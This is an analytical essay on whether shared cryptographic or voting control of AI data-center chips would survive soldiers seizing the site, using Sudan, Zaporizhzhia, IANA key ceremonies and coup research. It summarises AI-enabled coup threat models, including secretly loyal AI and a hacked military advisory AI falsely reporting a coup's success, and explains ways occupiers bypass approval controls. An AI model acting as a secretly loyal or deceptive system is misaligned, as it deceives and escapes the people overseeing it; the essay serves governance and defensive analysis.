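# Keys to AI compute when armed forces seize the data center

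## What is a key to AI compute, and what is an armed seizure?

Multiparty control of AI compute is a proposed arrangement under which a large data center may run its AI chips only with the approval of several independent people or bodies. Compute means computing power, and a keyholder is any person or body whose approval is required. Most writing on the idea comes from AI governance, where the usual concerns are a reckless company or a state that cheats on a treaty. In a coup, by contrast, soldiers who occupy the data center physically control the chips and have no reason to consult anyone, so a keyholder's refusal matters only if it still affects the machines.

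### What an AI data center contains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Its rule of thumb is that neighbouring buildings are less than 10 kilometres apart. The specialised hardware consists of AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally developed for computer graphics.

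One accelerator does little on its own. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes how the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin combines them. Several accelerators share a server with ordinary processors and memory, each rack of servers holds 72 accelerators, and a very fast network joins the racks so that hundreds of thousands of accelerators can train a single model in parallel. The network matters as much as the chips, because accelerators sit idle while they wait for data or for one another's results. Fairwater also has storage systems as long as five football fields and a cooling plant that pumps liquid through the servers, because air cannot carry off the heat.

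All of this needs a lot of electricity. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego.

The storage systems also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A site also needs staff to operate the building and manage training runs.

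Control of such a place matters at both stages of a model's life. Training takes more computation than any other stage of development. Afterwards the same kind of hardware runs the finished model, often in many copies at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest input to AI to govern: people can copy data, algorithms and trained models with little effort, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government can count them and keep people away from them. Their interest was in regulation, but an army can keep people away from chips at least as well as a regulator can. (Some small specialised models need far less compute, and no lock on large data centers would touch those.)

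### Votes and vetoes over the riskiest jobs

In about a page of the same paper, Sastry and colleagues suggest sharing control of very large computing jobs. A metaphorical "start switch" would be divided among several parties or handed to a third party, so that digital "votes" and "vetoes" decide who may use large amounts of compute. They wanted closer scrutiny of the riskiest training runs and the riskiest jobs that run finished models. They suggest using multisignature cryptography, for which engineers would modify the chips and their software so that a job starts only when every party has signed it. Within one country, they envision government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as signatories.

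They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Security systems called permissive action links require more than one authorised person to unlock a warhead, which lowers the risk from one person's error or malice.

Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They also raise the main objection, which is that shared control makes it harder for one actor to do something drastic alone but gives enormous power to every party with a veto. Past efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. A signatory also cannot judge a training run without details that the developer may want to keep secret.

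Later, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, included multiparty control in a proposed agreement among the states that produce advanced chips, describing it as "akin to distributing a veto". The proposal is aimed at smuggling, since a smuggler could not use a diverted chip without the signatories' approval. A seized data center is a similar case, because the people who have the chips also lack the authority to use them. However, an occupier finds the hardware already plugged in, while a smuggler has to move and reinstall it.

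*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns flexHEG, a design in which a tamper-protected processor attached to each accelerator would enforce rules about its use. One option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI compute by withholding operating licences. The paper comes closest to discussing coups in a footnote about countries whose militaries are largely AI-based. According to the footnote, whoever controls the AI systems in such a country has de facto control of the country, so hardware guarantees could help keep armed forces under democratic, civilian command.

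Approval by a single authority is now common in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include an authority's approval before a training run begins, and three include licensing through the chips' firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware.

Nobody has built a system that shares cryptographic control of AI compute among several parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute and put multiparty cryptographic control in "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility classes, noting that "No prototype exists". Ansari lists open questions about how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, who picks the signatories, and how much the approvals delay the start of a training run. Ansari rates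 licences that a chip checks on behalf of one regulator one class higher, or two where engineers can build on security features that commercial chips already have. Sharing the authority evidently adds doubts, most of which concern institutions as much as hardware.

### Voting keyholders and cryptographic keyholders

Two schemes can have the same members and the same rules and still differ in how the approvals take effect.

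A voting keyholder is one whose approval is counted by other people, or by ordinary software that other people control. Examples are a director who votes at a board meeting, a regulator who writes to a compliance office, and an official who clicks "approve" in the data center's scheduling program. The vote may be legally binding, and it normally works because the staff who start the job respect it. But the accelerators would run the same job without it, so the vote stops working once someone else commands the staff and the software.

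A cryptographic keyholder is a keyholder whose digital signature a chip must check before it will work. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. Here the message is a licence that lets a particular chip do a set amount of work. The amount of licensed work a chip has left is its usage allowance, and when that runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. The chip checks the signature itself, so the check doesn't require a network connection or a cooperative technician.

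This kind of licence limits how much a chip computes, but not what it computes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe a finer version, workload approval, in which a verifier signs each job separately. They rate its feasibility as medium, with an estimate of two to five years, and warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. The coarser licence avoids that problem, but if a keyholder signs for a month of harmless work, the licence also permits any other work that month.

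People who vote on an AI agent's compute may not hold the cryptographic key that authorises it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) design a scheme in which the people an AI agent affects spend a special currency for or against its continued operation. The formula gives many small contributions more weight than one large one: five supporters who give 4 each count for 100, while a single objector who gives 36 counts for 36. If support exceeds opposition by enough, and the agent stays within an independently certified safety limit, it receives a compute budget in the form of a signed licence. Chandra and colleagues call the decision self-enforcing because the budget is a signed licence, but the chips would check only the licence's signature, not the contributions. Some person or server has to turn the tally into a signature, and whoever holds that signing key is the cryptographic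 keyholder. The contributors are only voting keyholders unless they hold the signing key jointly.

Cryptographers already know how to divide control of a key among several people. A k-of-n rule requires approval from any k of the n keyholders. Each holds a key share, a secret part of the signing key that is useless until k shares are used together, and the chip checks one combined signature. Schemes of this kind had security proofs by 1994. The internet's naming system has a similar recovery arrangement, in which seven people hold card-like keys and five of them would travel to the United States to restart its security system after a catastrophe.

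If k of n parties must sign, blocking a job takes n − k + 1 refusals. When k equals n, every party must sign, so a single refusal or lost key blocks everything. When k is 1, a job is blocked only if everyone refuses. The flexHEG paper discusses using k = 1 for operating licences, where a signature from any one of a set of major states would suffice, so that no state could switch off another's chips without consensus. Raising k makes it harder to misuse the chips but easier for a few parties to block legitimate use, and no value of k guards well against both.

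### Takeover by procedure and takeover by force

A group can gain control of a data center without breaking any rule of the scheme that protects it. For example, a president could replace the head of the regulator with a friend, or a founder's allies could win a majority on the company's board. Every approval after that would be formally valid. Cryptography helps only a little, because a successor who lawfully inherits a key share produces the same signature as the previous holder.

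Orders can work even without a change of personnel. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers a directive the US government issued in 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. The directive restricted a product and involved no takeover, but the case gives an idea of how much a written instruction can do when the company obeys.

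An armed seizure is the physical occupation of a facility by force, bypassing the procedures that govern it. The occupier is the group that holds the data center afterwards, and it does not need to win the board's vote. It controls the doors, the servers, the network equipment and any staff it can frighten or persuade into working. It does not automatically have secrets kept in another city or country. A keyholder or key share is within reach if the occupier can capture, coerce or replace it. A government's soldiers can have a share within reach even if it is held far from the data center.

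Actual coups mix the two methods, as when soldiers occupy buildings in the morning and a decree dismisses officials by the afternoon. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, treats coups that use military AI separately from conventional coups and backsliding, and it includes distributing decision-making authority among its safeguards. Formal rules that distribute authority make takeover by procedure considerably harder, because each extra decision-maker is another person to win over or remove, but they do much less to stop soldiers, who can act without the decision-makers' approval.

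### A site with seven keyholders

An invented site of 100,000 accelerators can serve as an example of a large but not exceptional data center. Epoch AI measures sites in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, and by that measure 100,000 was the world record in September 2024. The record has since doubled about every seven months and stood near 760,000 in late May 2026. At Fairwater's density, the invented site would fill about 1,400 racks. Koopmanschap and Barten assume roughly one kilowatt per H100, and at that rate the site would draw about 100 megawatts.

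Work at this site needs five of seven approvals:

| Keyholder | Why a scheme might include it |
| --- | --- |
| The company's board | Answers for what the company does with its models |
| The site operator | Runs the building, and is often a different firm from the one that uses the chips |
| The national regulator | Enforces the rules on large AI jobs |
| A court officer | Can refuse an unlawful request without asking a minister |
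| The defence ministry | Has a security interest in what the site computes |
| A chip designer based abroad | Understands the hardware and could administer licences |
| An allied government | Has a stake in the site's use and sits outside the country's chain of command |

The site and its list of keyholders are fictional, and other lists would be just as defensible. Giving the company and the operator separate seats follows current practice. Oracle, for example, owns the Stargate site in Abilene, and OpenAI uses it. With seven keyholders and a threshold of five, 21 groups of five can approve a job, and any three keyholders can block it by refusing.

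The seven can approve jobs by voting or cryptographically. In the voting version, the operator's scheduling software counts the approvals and releases the job. In the cryptographic version, each of the seven holds a key share, and the accelerators run only on licences signed with five shares. In peacetime, five approvals start the work and three refusals prevent it in both versions. After an armed seizure, the occupier controls the vote count in the voting version because it controls the server that keeps it. In the cryptographic version, the occupier still has to obtain five shares before the usage allowances run out, or it loses the use of the accelerators.

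## What do soldiers gain by occupying a data center?

How much a lock on the chips troubles an occupier depends on what the soldiers came for. They may want to run the accelerators themselves, to stop someone else from running them, or to carry off the model weights in the storage system. At the invented site of 100,000 accelerators, the needs would look roughly like this:

| | To use the machines | To deny them to others | To take the weights away |
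| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Engineers who know the servers, the cooling plant and the scheduling software | Someone who can find the power switch | One or two people who know where the files are |
| Power | About 100 megawatts, day and night | None | Enough to run the storage system while the files copy |
| Network | The fast internal network, plus an outside link if people elsewhere use the models | None | None, if the thieves copy the files onto drives |
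| Passwords | Administrator access to the servers and the scheduling software | None | Access to the storage system, and the decryption key if the files are encrypted |
| Spare parts | More with every month | None | None, but the thieves need accelerators somewhere else |

A chip that checks licences obstructs only the first aim. An occupier who wants the accelerators idle loses nothing when the usage allowances run out. Thieves who want the model's weights can copy them from ordinary storage without using the accelerators. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Encryption helps if the decryption key is kept elsewhere, but an administrator under threat might hand it over, and a server that is already running the model has probably unlocked the files. The owner's other copies still work after the theft, and a lock on the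 captured chips has no effect on other chips the thieves later use to run the model.

### Switching off the networks in Khartoum

Sudan is the clearest case of denial. In April 2023 war broke out between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. By early 2024 the RSF held most of the capital, Khartoum, including the main data centers of the three big telephone and internet operators, Zain, MTN and Sudani. These buildings held the databases and switching equipment the networks depended on. No AI accelerators have been reported there.

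The occupation didn't stop the service at first. In Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*, Zain's managing director, El Fateh Orwa, says the RSF had let the company's technicians work normally at the site that served the whole country. The dispute began over Darfur, a western region under RSF control that had been without service for months. The RSF believed Zain had cut the region off deliberately, while Zain blamed the fighting. According to industry sources in Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024), RSF soldiers threatened a wider blackout unless engineers restored service there.

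According to a statement on allAfrica (2024), soldiers then raided the main switches of all three operators and ordered the engineers at gunpoint to cut all communications. They brought their own communications technicians to make sure the engineers obeyed. Orwa's account suggests they didn't need that much expertise. He said that cutting the service only required shutting down the generators, whereas restoring it meant letting Zain's technicians back to the controls. He also warned that the restart would get harder the longer it was delayed.

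Accounts of when this happened differ by several days. The allAfrica statement gives 4 February 2024, while Reuters' sources say that the RSF began on 5 February and finished two days later. Traffic measurements in Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* (2024) resolve most of the disagreement. Cloudflare, which connects with thousands of internet providers, lost traffic from MTN and Sudani's parent company, Sudatel, on 2 February, and from Zain on 7 February. The blackout therefore came in two steps, and Reuters' end date matches the second. The dates in between probably reflect when reports and accusations came out, though the raids may have gone on for several days. If the gunpoint order came on 4 February, two of the three networks were already down.

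The length of the blackout depends on which network is counted. Sudani's traffic began to return on 11 February, nine days after it disappeared. The operator had set up a new data center in Port Sudan, the Red Sea city where the army-led government had moved. Service returned in the army-held north and east, though Dabanga's sources called its quality "far from good". Zain's traffic began to return on 3 March. MTN announced its restoration only in May, according to Freedom House's *Sudan*. The Internet Society (2024) measured the whole disruption at 107 days and 9 hours from 2 February. The New Arab's *Sudan's communication blackout ends as Sudani network restored* (2024) gives only six days, which is about the gap between Reuters' start date and Sudani's return.

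An RSF source told Reuters on 5 February that the group had nothing to do with the outages. The RSF blamed the army and accused the telecommunications regulator, which had blamed the RSF, of siding with the army. The Committee to Protect Journalists wrote the same day that it could not determine the source of the shutdown (CPJ, 2024). Most of the evidence that has come out since then points to the RSF. The RSF held all three sites, Orwa said publicly that it had disconnected his generators, and four industry sources told Reuters much the same. The evidence for the gunpoint detail is weaker because it comes from a statement calling for sanctions on those responsible.

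Denial let the RSF apply pressure with almost no effort, but the pressure weakened once an operator could work from somewhere else. Sudani had a poor service running from Port Sudan in just over a week. Denial probably lasts longer against AI compute than against a phone company. The owner of the hypothetical site could move its model weights just as quickly if it kept a copy, but it would also need 100,000 accelerators that nobody else was using.

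### Holding a nuclear plant without running it

Nobody has reported an armed seizure of a large AI data center, so the best evidence about occupiers who want to use a complicated machine comes from another industry. On 3 March 2022, Russian tanks and other armoured vehicles approached the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Russia has controlled the plant ever since, and Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, runs it.

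The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had about 11,500 staff before the war. About two years into the occupation, Rosatom employed 4,500, according to the Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. Losses were worse among staff licensed to operate the reactors. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that legally owns the plant, says that 22 of 159 remain, while 122 left and 15 refused to sign contracts with Rosatom. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* (2026) reports these figures and cites an Energoatom official's estimate that training for such a job takes around ten years. Force did not solve the staffing problem. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, has found that Russia detained and abused at least 78 employees, yet Energoatom counts 2,500 who refused to sign.

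Energoatom has an interest in showing that Russia can't run its plant, and Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is less worried. In the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026), he calls the plant "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". The plant's Russian management made a similar claim to the IAEA in 2024, when the plant had about 5,000 staff, but the agency's experts on site could not talk freely to control room staff. Grossi and Energoatom can both be right, because keeping idle reactors cool takes far fewer qualified people than generating electricity with them.

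More than four years after the seizure, all six reactors are still shut down. According to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026), Russia first recognised the operating permits that Ukraine's regulator had issued before the war, and its own regulator has since issued new ones for three of the reactors. The managers expect a fourth in March 2027, but they say a permit doesn't guarantee a restart. Staffing is only one obstacle. In 2025, Grossi also named cooling water and a stable outside power supply as problems, and said his agency and Rosatom agreed it would be inadvisable to restart the plant during the fighting.

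Russia has held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant for more than four years and still needs electricity from Ukraine. Before the war the plant could draw on ten outside power lines, but the IAEA reported in June 2025 that it relied on one. On 25 November 2026 it lost its last line and fell back on diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports. To save fuel, the staff shut down two of the four generators that had started and turned off the site's heating. Repairs needed a local ceasefire, and Rosatom's head said that his operators were working on them with Ukrainian specialists, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine's power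 grid* (2026) reports that the plant was drawing power from Ukraine's grid again on 5 December.

An occupier probably depends less on the existing staff at a data center than at a nuclear plant. Engineers who run accelerators don't need ten years of training, and their mistakes waste computing time instead of causing a radiation leak. An occupier could also run half the racks badly and still get a lot of work done, but no responsible operator would run a reactor that way. However, the Stimson Center stresses that nuclear operators learn things about their particular plant that no manual contains, and the same is likely true of staff in a data center, where hundreds of thousands of parts have to work together. Rosatom could send in specialists from its other nuclear plants, but plotters in a country with only one or two large AI companies might have nobody to run the data center unless the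 old staff agree to stay.

### Striking a data center from the air

An attacker who only wants to stop others from using a data center does not need to enter it. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure, meaning computers that a company rents out to many customers over the internet. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, quotes Amazon's account that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage in some places. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which Amazon had designed to keep out intruders.

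Iran gained no computing capacity from the strikes. RUSI's analysts suggest three other motives. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, and they disrupted payments and banking for ordinary people. They might also have hit computers that American or Israeli forces used, although Iran probably didn't know whether those forces were using them. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and the disruption seems to have stayed mostly local.

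Iran had less control over what happened after its strike than the RSF had in Khartoum. The RSF could offer to turn the generators back on, and could let engineers work one month and stop them the next, while Iran could only strike again. But a government that has lost a data center to plotters could also bomb it, if it still commands an air force and is prepared to destroy the accelerators along with the plotters' access to them.

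### Why coups succeed

A coup is different from a civil war, an invasion or an air attack. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting chief executive. Soldiers who occupied a data center but left the president alone would not meet this definition, and neither would a foreign army. A data center is therefore useful to coup plotters only if it helps them take over the government or keep control of it.

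Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". The alternative was to ask whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but researchers can rarely find out what plotters wanted. The seven-day rule settles some awkward cases, such as the 1991 removal of Mikhail Gorbachev, which counts as a failure because the plotters kept him from power for only three days. Powell and Thyne still apply the rule to new events. After an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they promised on the website they maintain for their data to record the outcome within a week.

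The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, has a broader count of 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, made up of 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Conspiracies are the least reliable category, and Powell and Thyne leave them out, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Without them, about 54 percent of attempts succeeded (472 of 880). Nearly all of those successful coups happened before large AI data centers existed.

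In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why some coups succeed and others fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing, rather than as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. An officer who hears that a coup has begun mostly wants to avoid ending up on the losing side, so he tries to guess what the other officers will do while they try to guess what he will do. The plotters win if they can make everyone believe that they have already won. According to the political science website Good Authority, they do this by convincing the armed forces that almost everybody supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. This is why plotters so often try to take the radio station first. It also explains why coups tend to involve little bloodshed, since officers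 don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

Singh based the theory on statistics and on hundreds of hours of interviews about coup attempts in Ghana. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, finds it persuasive but thinks he gives control of information too much weight. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper, and the coup still failed. Singh answers that the message has to be convincing as well as widely heard, and he points to a coup attempt by Hugo Chávez that had wide support but failed after the plotters put out a garbled message. Rabinowitz's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that plotters may only be able to send a convincing message if the army already regards the government as illegitimate. In that case, the broadcast gets credit for something that was already true.

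Even in a weaker form, the theory suggests that a data center is a poor target on the first morning of a coup. Seizing one doesn't show wavering officers who is winning, and a battalion guarding it can't also hold the television station. A data center would be a better target if the army's own communications ran through it, or if the government needed its computers to organise a response. Soldiers would then have a reason to switch it off, which takes very little skill and which no keyholder could prevent.

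### What captured compute could add

Singh's theory depends on soldiers who must decide what to do by guessing what the others will do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their Forethought report that advanced AI could replace those soldiers. Even dictators need other people to fight and govern, and those people can refuse. If robots and drones that obeyed one person replaced soldiers, that person would not need to persuade anyone, and the machines would not have to guess what others would do. The army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

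The authors were describing AI much more capable than what existed when they wrote, in April 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. A larger difficulty for plotters who capture compute only during the coup is that most of the argument assumes years of preparation. The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- The state's forces have deployed autonomous weapons whose command structure gives one leader too much authority. That leader already has control and doesn't need to storm a data center to get it.
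- The weapons contain AI that a developer has secretly made loyal to someone. The developer has to do this well before the army buys the system, so soldiers who arrive on the day of the coup are too late.
- The plotters hack the army's autonomous weapons. Captured compute could help here, if the site holds a model that is much better at hacking than anyone else's. But the report's scenario relies on exclusive access, and taking one site leaves any copies elsewhere in other hands. The plotters would also have to find the weaknesses and use them in the middle of a coup.
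- Someone uses AI to design and build a private army in secret. This is the only route that works without autonomous weapons already in the state's forces. It needs factories and months of secrecy, and nobody can occupy a large data center in secret.

Captured compute has little to add to the first two and the last, then, and may help somewhat with hacking.

The report's account of more conventional coups fits better. In one of its scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh's plotters use a radio station in the same way. If such a system ran in the occupied building, soldiers might get the same effect by taking over its servers, and they would need only a small share of the accelerators. This would work only in an army that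 already trusted the system, and an officer who knew the building had been seized would have good reason to ignore the advice.

Compute could matter more after the first week. New rulers usually need civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, so strikes and quiet refusal can hurt them. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could make such resistance ineffective and could eventually replace even the coup's own supporters. They estimate that by 2030, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. An occupier with one site could run only a fraction of that number, and would need the models as well as the chips. Still, this is the part of their argument that applies most directly to plotters who had no special access to AI before the coup.

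It is also the part that depends most on running the machines, which takes staff, electricity and spare parts. A lock that stopped the chips after a few weeks would therefore do little to prevent ordinary soldiers from winning a coup, but it could take away a tool the winners wanted for staying in power. If the chips still had more than a week of usage allowance when the soldiers arrived, the plotters could pass Powell and Thyne's test before they needed a new signature.

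## Why does a keyholder's vote fail once the building is taken?

Suppose soldiers hold the invented site and want to run a job that matches the capital's phone records against a list of opposition members. Four of the seven keyholders have approved it and two have refused, so the court officer, who works in another city, has the deciding vote. The court officer refuses. Under the five-of-seven rule the job may not start, but whether it does depends on where the approvals are counted.

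### One refusal, counted in three places

In the simplest design, people count the votes. A compliance manager collects the seven answers by email, finds only four approvals and tells the engineers on shift not to start the job. That instruction is the only thing that stops them. An occupier can ignore the count and order an engineer to start the job, or replace the compliance manager with someone who reports a different count. It can also change the rule, for instance with a decree that the defence ministry's approval is enough in an emergency. A decree takes longer, but it gives nervous engineers a document they can cite.

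Moving the count to a server makes the arrangement look much more secure. Each keyholder signs an approval with their own secret key, and the server verifies the signatures. Once it has five, it signs a licence with its own master key, and the accelerators run only on licences signed with that key. Firms that hold cryptocurrency for clients already use something similar. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes a rule engine that checks each approver's signature on a proposed transaction and then signs the transaction with a master key. Porechna calls this separation of approving from signing "procedural" because it relies on trusted code to count the approvals.

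The chips check only the master key's signature, and the master key is on a machine in the occupied building. The occupier can't forge the court officer's signature, but it doesn't need to, because a technician with administrator access can lower the threshold from five to four, register new keyholders whose secret keys the soldiers hold, or call the signing function directly and skip the count.

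If the server is in another country, though, the soldiers can't get the master key, and the chips stop once their usage allowances run out. But whoever runs the server is then the site's only cryptographic keyholder. The court officer still has only a vote, and the server's operator could ignore it as easily as the soldiers could if they held the server.

Porechna proposes a stronger version for custody firms. Each approver also holds secret shares, and the shares of enough approvers combine into a one-time code for that particular transaction. A tamper-resistant device guards the master key and signs only if the code is correct. Someone who steals the approvers' signing keys but not their shares cannot produce the code, and even replacing a member's key needs authorisation. Editing a file on the server would no longer work, so an occupier would have to break into the device, on which the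 whole scheme depends.

In the design where the chips count, there is no master key to guard, and four key shares produce nothing that the chips will accept. The soldiers can't lower the threshold on a server, because the threshold comes from the way the keyholders divided the key in the first place. To run the job for longer than the existing allowances permit, they need one more share, from the court officer or from one of the other two who refused. (Otherwise they have to defeat the chip's own check, which is a question about hardware.)

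### A test for voting keyholders

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), by researchers at a Chinese security company, gives a general method for this kind of question. It distinguishes whether an action is permitted from whether it occurs. A group has "execution authority" if it can make the action occur without needing a decision from anyone outside the group. The analysis has to include unusual routes, such as software updates, emergency overrides and the recovery of lost credentials. A separate component adds no real separation if one party can change its rule, fabricate all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it. When the researchers applied the method to their own company's protocol, they found that ordinary operation needed five independently controlled parties, but a route that involved replacing a certificate needed only three.

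A keyholder has only a vote, whatever the law or the contract calls the role, if the chips in an occupied data center still run when that keyholder says no and everyone in the building says yes. This test must count the staff as saying yes, because an occupier may frighten them into agreeing. It must also treat anything in the manager's safe as available to the occupier. The test applies after the usage allowances run out, since until then the chips run on licences they already have.

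In the voting version of the invented site, the chips run whichever of the seven refuses. They also run if all seven refuse together. The refusals are not all equally useless, however:

| Keyholder | Way past a refusal | What the refusal may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's board | Deal with the managers on site, or install new directors | Tell customers and lenders that the company did not agree |
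| The site operator | Give orders to its staff directly | Make it easier for staff to say no |
| The national regulator | Ignore the letter, or appoint a new regulator | Put on record that the job had no permission |
| A court officer | Ignore the ruling | Give prosecutors something to use later |
| The defence ministry | None needed if the minister backs the coup; otherwise ignore it | Show other units that the order came from outside the chain of command |
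| A chip designer based abroad | Delete its account from the approval software | Warn other customers and other governments |
| An allied government | Delete its account too | Suggest that it may not recognise the new rulers |

The site operator comes closest to having real power, but this has little to do with its vote. Its engineers can refuse to work, as thousands of employees at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant did without a vote in any approval scheme. The local electricity company has no vote either, but it would do better on the test than any of the seven voters, at least after the backup generators ran out of fuel.

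### The safes in El Segundo

Smartcards and safes don't make a voter a cryptographic keyholder if they are all in the same building. The civilian scheme that protects the root zone, the top-level directory of the internet's naming system, shows why, and its records are unusually open. A digital signature on part of the directory lets computers elsewhere detect forged entries. IANA, which manages the root zone, keeps the signing key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold a key and sign with it internally. IANA has one site in El Segundo, California, and a replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Every three months, it normally flies some of the keyholders to one of the two for a filmed signing ceremony.

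Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a device signs only after it has received the credentials of three of the site's seven keyholders, none of whom may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root zone. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the smartcards holding these credentials stay on site in safe deposit boxes, and each keyholder takes away only an ordinary physical key to a box. The boxes are in one safe and the signing devices are in another in the same room. Staff know both combinations, and opening a box takes a staff member's key as well as the keyholder's. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy.

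On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, workers were replacing the locks on the two safes when one would not open, although its lock indicated that the combination was correct. A locksmith had to drill it open. IANA's head, Kim Davies, writes in *Root KSK Updates* that this took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's defences against burglars. The ceremony took place on Saturday 15 February, three days late. Davies counts four days, probably because IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) gives the start time as 01:00 on 16 February in universal time.

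The drilled safe was very probably the one that held the signing equipment. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) doesn't identify the safe. But *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written for the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, APNIC, by a keyholder who attended, has a photo caption that places one of the signing devices in it. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) also places signing equipment there. The drilling gave the staff access to the signing devices, but they still could not sign, because the smartcards were in the other safe and the ceremony needed three keyholders. Exactly three were able to stay for the extra days.

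That is a good result against a burglar who steals one of the devices, but it is much less reassuring against people who hold the whole site, because they can also drill open the deposit boxes. Two months later, when the pandemic kept the keyholders at home, The Register reports that the staff considered drilling the boxes. Instead, four keyholders sent in their keys in tamper-evident bags and watched by video while staff stood in for them. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* explains that IANA had revised its rules to allow this. The keyholders agreed to all of it, but IANA needed only about two months to change the rule and replace the people who normally enforce it, and an occupier would want to do both.

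IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now includes drilling the keyholders' safe deposit boxes. Staff film the event and drill if the keyholders can't come, their keys aren't there, and the current signatures would expire before a rescheduled ceremony. Even if all seven El Segundo keyholders refused, the device would sign once somebody had drilled three boxes, provided everyone at the site agreed to go ahead.

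IANA had reasons to design the ceremony this way. According to Davies's slides, the sites are supposed to allow signing in a disaster without the minimum number of keyholders, because a root zone without valid signatures would be a serious problem for the internet. IANA's policy also shows that secret misuse worries it most: "Undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key is "completely unacceptable". Cameras, outside auditors and keyholders who vouch for the ceremony are good protection against people who want to misuse the key in secret, but soldiers who seize the building openly don't need secrecy.

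IANA's recovery keyholders, who would travel to restart the system after a catastrophe, keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places near them, so occupying El Segundo wouldn't give anyone access to the shares. If they are also unavailable, IANA plans to generate and publish a temporary key. Other people's computers would then have to accept the new key, and Davies's team had proposed publishing any routine replacement at least two years before its first use. An occupier of a data center wouldn't face that delay, because the chips that check the licences are in the occupied building.

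### What a powerless refusal can still do

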